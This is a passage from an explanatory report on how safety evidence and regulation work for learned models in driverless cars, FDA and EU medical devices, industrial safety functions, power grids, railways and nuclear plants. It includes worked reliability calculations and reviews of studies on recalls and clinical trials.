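The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If that death is counted regardless of fault, the 95 percent upper limit on the fleet's death rate is well above the human rate. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but the death count can't yet confirm it.

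### What crash counts leave out

Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for service and describes its crash data as "retrospective validation". The difference matters because dangerous driving doesn't always end in a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and federal crash reports rarely include such incidents.

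On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode doesn't change the 82 percent figure.

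The injury comparison is also weak evidence about freeways. An earlier version of the data used human benchmarks for surface streets, and driving on those streets doesn't test how the software handles a construction closure at freeway speed. Several cars made the same mistake because they run the same software. A fleet can repeat such an error wherever the conditions recur, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure endangers one stretch of road.

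Makers fix such problems through recalls. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars, some of which had driven past stopped school buses. By 30 November 2026 it had issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall shows that some claim in the safety case was wrong or missing, but it doesn't prove that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. After the update, the maker has to show that the new software hasn't made something else worse.

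### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Recalls and permits depend on what companies tell regulators. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it relied on the software having correctly identified what the car had hit and where the woman was.

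Cruise staff met officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. They meant officials to see it in the video, but poor internet connections probably kept some from seeing that part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and the information the company had withheld.

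In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars to change how the cars respond after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Officials could not act on the dragging until they knew of it, and Cruise held the recordings. Britain's Act makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold required information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Regulators could also require companies to hand over the full sensor recording of every injury crash, so that they would rely less on company staff to decide what to show them.

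## Approval and clinical evidence for medical AI

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas carmakers there certify their own vehicles. The FDA has authorised many more machine-learning models than any aviation or road regulator. Its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three quarters of them were in radiology. For most of these devices, the maker only had to compare the product with one already on the market, and did not have to show that patients do better when doctors use it.

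### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route.

| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk (class II), with a similar product already on sale | The device is "substantially equivalent" to that product |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar product on sale | The device is safe and effective enough for its stated use |
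| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk (class III) | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |

Of the first 691 devices on the FDA's list, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through PMA.

Suppose a company has built a program that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans, so that radiologists read those scans first. To use the 510(k) route, the company names an existing product, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its program is as safe and effective as the predicate. It might run the program on a few hundred stored scans that radiologists have already labelled, and report how many bleeds the program found and how many false alarms it raised.

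Substantial equivalence does not require the company to test the program on new patients, or to show that faster reading saves lives. The predicate may not have passed such tests either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Performance could also decline along the chain. If each program finds 2 percent fewer bleeds than its predicate, and reviewers treat that as equivalent, the fifth successor finds about 10 percent fewer than the original. The FDA can limit this by setting special controls, which are requirements that every device of a given type must meet.

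Those controls are usually set when the first device of the type goes through De Novo. The system now sold as LumineticsCore did so in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where the system found 87 percent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others. Later products of the same type can name it as their predicate.

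Some medical software needs no authorisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a 2016 law exempts certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the FDA exempted more decision-support tools at the start of 2026. The exemption makes sense for a program that quotes a dosing guideline, but it is harder to justify for a learned model, because a doctor who sees the inputs still can't tell how the model weighed them.

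### Updating a model under a change control plan

A maker that changes a device significantly normally has to submit a new application. That suits a hip implant better than a learned model, which the maker may want to retrain every few months. Since 2022 US law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA settled its advice on these plans for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists three parts, which for the brain-bleed program might look like this:

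- **Planned changes.** The company will retrain the program on scans from new models of CT scanner. The intended use stays the same.
- **Protocol.** Each new version has to find at least 380 of 400 bleeds in a test set that the developers never train on, with 80 bleeds from each of five scanner models. It must also stay below a set number of false alarms.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining on new scanners could make the program worse on old ones, so the company reports results for each scanner separately.

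If a version passes, the company installs it and updates the labelling; otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. The company would still need a new application to use the program on children, or to let hospitals leave unflagged scans unread.

Such a test is less precise than it looks. A version that finds exactly 380 of the 400 bleeds could have a true detection rate of about 92 to 97 percent. For a single scanner, finding 76 of 80 bleeds is consistent with a true rate of 88 to 99 percent. Repeated attempts also weaken the test, as they do in aviation. If the company tries ten versions that each have a true detection rate of 93 percent, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about half. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test scans.

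Change control plans are a compromise between freezing a model, as the draft aviation standard does, and letting it learn in service.

The FDA has also promised broader, non-binding guidance on managing a learned model from design through to use. In January 2025 it published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), marked "not for implementation". The draft covers bias, transparency and how to monitor models for declining accuracy. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, and in April 2026 the head of its device centre said that staff were still working through comments. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has now moved it to the top-priority list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

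### European device rules

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. If the device is above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an organisation designated by a national government) usually has to assess it first. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The software moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The brain-bleed program could therefore be in a stricter class in Europe than in the United States.

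European guidance divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. For a program that measures breast density to estimate cancer risk, the maker would show that density is linked to cancer, that the program measures it accurately, and that the results are useful for the intended patients. The maker can rely on data about an equivalent device instead of running a new clinical study, but it needs enough access to the other maker's data to justify the comparison. In the United States, a company can name a competitor's product as its predicate without the competitor's cooperation.

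The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for devices that a notified body must assess. Changes that the maker defined in the original assessment don't require a new one. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, and a month later it proposed moving most of them out of the AI Act and into device law.

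### From stored scans to randomised trials

Clinical evidence for a learned model comes in roughly four grades, and each deals with a weakness of the one before.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | Run the model on stored cases, often from the hospitals that supplied its training data | Other hospitals have different patients, equipment and habits |
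| External validation | Run it on patients from other hospitals or later years | Doctors may ignore the output or rely on it too much |
| Prospective study | Run it on new patients as they arrive, following a plan fixed in advance | Without a comparison group, nobody knows how the patients would have done otherwise |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the model | The result may not hold for other products, hospitals or versions |

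The best-known example of a model that looked good on its developer's data is the sepsis model from Epic, which sells the patient-record software that many US hospitals use. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it without any FDA review. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient visits to three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

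Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. As Abulibdeh and colleagues recount, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 stays for each patient they might otherwise have treated late.

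Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2022 Epic revised the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then studied about 77,000 further hospital stays at Michigan. The original model's AUC was 0.62 on predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and it fell to about the level of chance when the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Including those later predictions in a retrospective test can make such a model look much more useful than it is.

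A weak model can still help some patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland to care with or without alerts from Epic's model. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent about a day and a half more alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. This was one small trial in one emergency department, and the benefit may have come largely from involving the pharmacists. But it shows that hospitals can't judge whether a model helps from its accuracy alone, because that also depends on what staff do with the alerts. Hospitals therefore have good reason to run their own acceptance tests.

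The strongest evidence for any medical AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

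*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) followed the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. These are called interval cancers because they appear between one screening and the next.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
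| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups, and interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The result was enough to show that the AI-supported method was not much worse than two radiologists, which was the trial's main purpose.

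The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is hard to interpret because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next round. Showing an effect on deaths would take many more years and probably a larger trial. The trial covered only one AI system in one country, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

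Very few products have evidence of this quality. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and found registered trials for 34. Twelve devices had results published in a journal, and three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. A quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants. In radiology, only 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

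These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, which can miss trials that independent researchers start after a device is on sale, as happened in Sweden. A separate search for published outcome studies relied on product and company names, which papers don't always mention. Even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is ten times higher, it is still about 2 percent of the total. Some devices don't need such a trial, such as a program that only sharpens an image. But for a device that changes who gets treated, accuracy on stored cases doesn't show whether patients do better.

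### What recalls reveal

If weak evidence lets bad devices through, those devices should later be recalled more often. In device law, a recall means that a company corrects or removes a product. Two studies have looked for this pattern.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The researchers used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices into those with no clinical validation, validation on stored data, or a prospective study. After adjusting for specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020, they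 found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for validated devices (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4 percent of validated devices had a recall, that ratio would mean about 10 percent of the others did.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and measured the time from authorisation to recall.

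| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, but other differences between the devices might explain it. For example, makers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only devices. Recalls of AI-enabled scanners have involved jammed locking mechanisms and lubricating grease that left marks on images. Testing the learned model would never have revealed these faults.

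Ren and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, using a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups. For devices with missing study information the ratio was 1.39, meaning an estimated recall rate 39 percent higher than for devices with a study. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Because this range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference, as well as with anything from a slightly lower rate to one more than three times as high.

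They still counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80 percent probability, estimated by their Bayesian method, that the true ratio was above 1. The usual rule that a 95 percent interval must exclude 1 corresponds to a threshold of 97.5 percent. With more than 30 factors under test, the 80 percent rule could flag about a dozen as raising or lowering risk even if none had any effect. The model's assumption that most factors matter little reduces this risk, but some odd results remained. Reported temperature problems were linked to a lower risk of recall, although only ten devices had such reports and one of those had been recalled.

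For a typical imaging device with no reported problems, the model estimates the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. This gap is much smaller than in the raw figures. The model may understate the gap because it also adjusts for safety problems reported after sale. If a missing study leads to more problems in use, and those lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the study's effect from the estimate.

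The second study adds less support to the first than it seems to, because both start from the FDA's list as it stood in 2024 and so cover largely the same devices and recalls. Both also rely on public summaries, which may leave out studies that the makers did.

A device's chance of being recalled also depends on how widely hospitals use it. Suppose two programs each make one obvious error per 100,000 scans. The first reads a million scans a year, so hospitals will see about ten of these errors annually, and the maker will probably hear of them. The second reads 5,000 scans a year, so its first obvious error may take 20 years to appear. The two programs are equally safe, but only the first is likely to be recalled.

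Neither study adjusts for the number of scans or hospitals. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. The odds ratio for these companies was 5.9, larger than that for missing validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more devices and have more staff to investigate complaints. A hospital that avoided every recalled product might end up choosing products that have hardly been used.

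Together, the two studies make it plausible that devices without clinical studies have more faults, but they can't show how much a clinical study would reduce recalls. A missed diagnosis may also never lead to a recall, because the hospital often can't tell whether the disease was visible on the original scan.

### Generative AI

Generative models are harder to fit into this system because they produce free text or images instead of a fixed set of answers. A brain-bleed detector is either right or wrong about each scan. A chatbot that advises patients after surgery can receive any question, can word its reply in many acceptable ways, and may answer the same question differently the next day. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative device by June 2026. In March the FDA gave RecovryAI's patient-facing application a "breakthrough" designation,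 which speeds up review but isn't an authorisation. In Europe, Prof. Valmed, a German system that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, got a class IIb CE mark in 2025 under the ordinary device rules.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the main ideas. The FDA would judge risk by how much harm a wrong output could do and by how independently the system acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. Evaluation before sale would work somewhat like medical training. A system would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety, then have to show that it works in conditions closer to practice. It might, for example, answer actors playing patients, or run in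 a hospital without anyone acting on its output.

Lenz, who advises device companies, objects that the paper doesn't explain how to write requirements for a system whose outputs vary. Makers normally derive the pass mark for a test from a device's written requirements. Requirements are also hard to write for learned models in aircraft, but there engineers can at least define the right answer for each image. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027.

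The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It already runs a similar pilot, TEMPO, in which it may choose not to enforce certain requirements for digital health devices while it collects evidence from their use. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested accepting more uncertainty before sale in the past but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

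The case for the trade depends on how good the monitoring is. Waiting for complaints would miss many errors, since patients often can't tell that advice was wrong. Having clinicians review a random sample of conversations would be better, but as with other failure-free testing, a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If clinicians review 300 conversations and find no dangerous advice, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are dangerous. For a chatbot that handles a million conversations a year, that could still mean almost 10,000 dangerous ones. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are dangerous, they would have to review about 30,000 conversations for each major version of the model and again find no dangerous advice.

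## Learned models in power, rail, nuclear and industrial control

Industrial plants, railways and power stations usually have separate equipment used only to prevent accidents. It might shut off a gas supply when sensors detect a leak, or stop a train that passes a red signal. Engineers call each of these actions a safety function. A company can often use a learned model elsewhere in the system without having the model certified, as long as the safety functions work without it.

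The basic standard for these functions is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. *AI at work* (2021) describes standards derived from it for particular fields, including IEC 61511 for the process industry and IEC 62061 for machinery, and points out that IEC 61508 did not consider the specific characteristics of AI.

### How engineers set a safety integrity level

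As in aviation, engineers first assess the risk from each hazard and must reduce any risk that is higher than people tolerate. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, summarises the order that IEC 61508 recommends: make the design itself safer, then add protective devices, then rely on information for users. At a station that fuels ships with compressed hydrogen, designers might put equipment on an open deck, where leaks disperse, before adding sensors and shut-off valves.

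The remaining risk determines how reliable the protective device has to be, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The last column is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the middle column is for those it needs more often or all the time.

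Suppose a hydrogen station has a serious leak in an enclosed space once every five years, and each leak would cause an explosion unless an emergency shutdown closed the valves. If the tolerable rate is one explosion in 10,000 years, the probability that the shutdown fails when needed can be at most

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/5) = 0.0005

which is in the band for SIL 3. If ventilation alone prevented nine out of ten explosions, the limit would rise to 0.005, or SIL 2. The same shutdown can therefore need a different level in a different plant.

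Engineers check a design by adding up the failure probabilities of its parts. If the sensors fail in 2 out of 10,000 demands, the control logic in 0.5 and the valves in 2, the total is 0.00045, just within the SIL 3 design's limit. As in aviation, this method works only for hardware. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing techniques, with more rigour at higher SILs.

### Where a learned model fits poorly

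Suppose the station replaced the control logic with a learned model that recognised 99 percent of serious leaks. The shutdown would then fail about once in 100 demands, and an explosion would occur about every 480 years, roughly 20 times the tolerable rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a better model meets the limit of 0.0005, engineers would have to test it on about 6,000 serious leaks without a miss. The station has a serious leak only once every five years, so they would have to stage or simulate nearly all of them.

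A learned model also makes it hard to deal with hazards one at a time. According to ISO/IEC (2024), engineers usually design protective measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and check each one separately. A developer can add examples of slow leaks to a model's training data, but retraining may change how the model responds to fast leaks. The developer then has to retest the model on every hazard. ISO/IEC suggests building the test data around the hazard analysis, with enough varied examples of each dangerous situation, and checking that the results stay stable when the inputs vary slightly.

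The station does not need a learned model for the shutdown, because a sensor can measure hydrogen directly and simple logic can close the valves at a fixed concentration. It is harder to decide whether to use a learned model where no simple sensor can detect the danger.

### Classes of AI and classes of use

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can check it. The examples below apply its usage levels to the hydrogen station.

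| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety system | Closes the valves |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but makes no decisions for it | Diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automated decisions | Generates the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, where the function makes no automated decisions | Helps to design an operator's display |
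| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Is isolated and can't affect the safety function | Forecasts hydrogen sales |

The report then divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. A product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

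Under TR 5469, developers working at levels A1 to C can use class I under existing standards and class II with extra requirements, but they have no acceptable route for class III. At level D, existing methods of reducing risk are enough for any class, and the model may keep learning in service. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D.

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) make that claim for a model that advises operators during hydrogen fuelling. The model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, then predicts within seconds how the gas will spread and how uncertain the prediction is. Operators could then act before the hydrogen reaches 4 percent of the air, the lowest concentration at which it can burn. At that concentration, a conventional shutdown system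 closes the valves, whatever the model predicts.

Level D still seems too lenient, even though the model can't block the shutdown. ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this model is meant to do that. It could also make the shutdown act more often, if a reassuring forecast led operators to ignore a leak they would otherwise have stopped. If serious leaks then reached the shutdown every two years instead of every five, the explosion rate in the earlier example would rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 4,000. The model and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings in this design, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

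Flehmig and colleagues tested the model on data from an experimental channel because they knew of no open data from a ship's tank space. The model's average error in predicting the concentration was about 0.018. If that figure is a fraction of the air by volume, the error is nearly half of the 4 percent limit, so operators would have to account for the stated uncertainty.

TR 5469 only gives information, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. The British standards body BSI says industries find it hard to adopt AI because existing safety standards do not fully cover it. The new specification will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for designing safety functions.

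ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still under development in October 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is published, developers and assessors have to agree case by case on the extra requirements for class II.

### Power grids

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so they use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to keep. A learned forecast is therefore advisory, and reserves and conventional protection deal with its errors. If a model predicts 5,000 megawatts of solar power and only 4,000 arrive, a reserve of 1,200 megawatts covers the gap. But if the operator has cut the reserve to 800 because forecasts have been good for years, automatic relays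 may have to disconnect customers. The forecast doesn't control the relays, but it can affect how often they act, as in level C.

Some models may also take control actions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists established and potential uses in industrial plants, including small models in local controllers that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Keeping equipment in a safe state is close to a safety function, but CISA names no product or safety integrity level for this use. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents reroute power across a simulated grid. The competitions show that a model can find useful actions, but simulation provides limited evidence about rare failures on a real grid.

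### Obstacle detection on trains

Driverless metros usually avoid the need to recognise obstacles by fencing off the track and fitting platform doors, so their safety functions can be conventional. On the Copenhagen metro, for example, the functions that keep trains off conflicting routes and control their speed are SIL 4, and the one that manages the train doors is SIL 3.

People and animals can get onto an ordinary railway at level crossings and along long stretches of track. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide spans about one pixel in an image from a camera with 0.02 degrees per pixel. A learned model may be the best way to interpret such images, but stopping the train safely then depends on the model detecting the person in time.

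*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train maker Alstom, says that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. The paper specifically rules out its current use for detecting obstacles on the track. Railways instead use models to analyse equipment, for example to predict faults in the machines that move railway points or to find damage in photographs of wheels.

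Lefebvre Renard and colleagues call for more research on robustness, explanations and the conditions in which a model may operate. One proposal is to calculate the local robustness of each answer during operation and trigger a fallback if it is too low, although a robust answer can still be wrong. They also warn that explanations produced after training may misrepresent how a model reached its answer. For now, they trust only models simple enough for engineers to read directly, which probably excludes most models that interpret camera images.

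### The nuclear regulators' joint position

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out their shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper imposes no requirements, and approval by one regulator doesn't bind the others. It discusses how independently an AI system acts and how much its failure could affect safety.

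The regulators see the most flexibility where AI only analyses or advises and its failure would have little effect on safety. If AI helps people design or maintain a safety system, they can check its output before using it, but the check needs to be thorough because an unnoticed error could be serious. If AI controls or protects a reactor, people may not have time to check its output, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

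Even a model that only analyses maintenance data can affect safety. In one of the regulators' examples, the model recommends less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine then shuts down more often, and each shutdown may require the reactor's protection system to act. AI can also reduce risk, for example by handling radioactive material in a sealed box so that workers receive less radiation. The regulators accept that this benefit could outweigh a small risk of damage to the box.

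The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because engineers could calculate an upper bound from thousands of simulated demands on the component, as they did for conventional software at Sizewell B. That bound would support a safety claim only if the simulated accidents represented real ones. Rather than rely on a failure probability, the regulators would use conventional systems to limit what the AI can do, and they prefer the simplest technology that can do the job. They reported limited experience with AI in nuclear safety, and said much of the work was still at the research stage.

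### Guidance on industrial computers

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies expect predictive models to work mainly near the equipment and language models mainly in business offices, often on data copied out of the plant. They advise plants to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, and to keep a way of returning to conventional or manual operation. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

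Plant operators who serve as the fallback for a model have the same limits as safety drivers in cars. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators may lose the skill to run equipment without the model, so they need to practise manual operation.

### Few failures to learn from

CISA gives a fictional example of a company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists needless replacement of equipment as the risk, but a missed failure could be worse and would be harder to test for. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model catches at least 90 percent of failures, a tester would need 29 failures without a miss. A plant with four generators that each fail on average once in 20 years would take about 145 years to record that many, while a supplier with data from 400 such generators would need about a year and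 a half.

Suppliers therefore have much better evidence than individual plants, but data from other sites may not apply. In the nuclear regulators' example of this distribution shift, a plant moves a fire-detection model from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment. Old equipment adds to the problem because it often lacks standard data formats and enough computing power. Sending the data to a remote computer may help with analysis, but the results can arrive too late for control.

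### Faults and attacks that reach many sites

When many plants use the same model, they can fail together. Suppose a grid has 1,000 megawatts of reserve and 40 wind farms that each supply 50 megawatts. The reserve is ample if the farms fail rarely and independently, but if they all use a control model that shuts them down by mistake in the same storm, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts at once. Operators can catch some faults early by installing updates at different times, but they won't catch a fault that appears only in a rare storm this way. The nuclear regulators raise the same concern about AI systems shared by several reactors.

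The calculation for the hydrogen shutdown multiplies the rate of leaks by the probability that the shutdown fails, which assumes that the two are independent. An attacker could break that assumption by causing a leak and disabling the shutdown at the same time. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data or software to bypass safety measures, and that a central store of plant data could help them plan attacks.

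CISA recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the plant. An attacker who took over a forecasting model could mislead operators but could not use that connection to move valves. TS 22440 will include only general considerations about how security threats affect safety, according to BSI, so a certificate based on it would not by itself show that a plant can withstand an attack.

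## What developers know that buyers cannot check

A supplier of industrial models may have failure data from hundreds of generators, while a plant that buys from it has almost none. Buyers of learned models in other fields are in a similar position. A hospital considering a program that flags brain bleeds on CT scans can read the manual and perhaps try the program on a few hundred of its own scans, but the developer has much more information.

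| | What the developer can see | What the hospital usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which hospitals and scanners the scans came from, and who labelled them | A total number of scans, if that |
| Failed tests | Every version it tried and every test it failed | The result of one successful test |
| Results by subgroup | Detection rates by age, sex and scanner model | One overall rate |
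| Known failure modes | The kinds of bleed that the program tends to miss | General warnings |
| Update history | What each update changed, and what it made worse | A version number |

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for reading X-rays whose predictions depended partly on the type of machine that took the image. Such a model might look accurate at a hospital that uses one kind of machine for its sickest patients, and do much worse at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone. The second hospital could avoid a bad purchase if it knew about the flaw.

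### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Before the sale, the main problem is that the developer knows how good the finished model is and the buyer doesn't. Bad products can then crowd out good ones, which economists call adverse selection. After the sale, the buyer also depends on the developer to do work the buyer can't see, such as looking for new failures, investigating complaints and retesting each update. The risk that the developer will do less of this work than it promised is called moral hazard.

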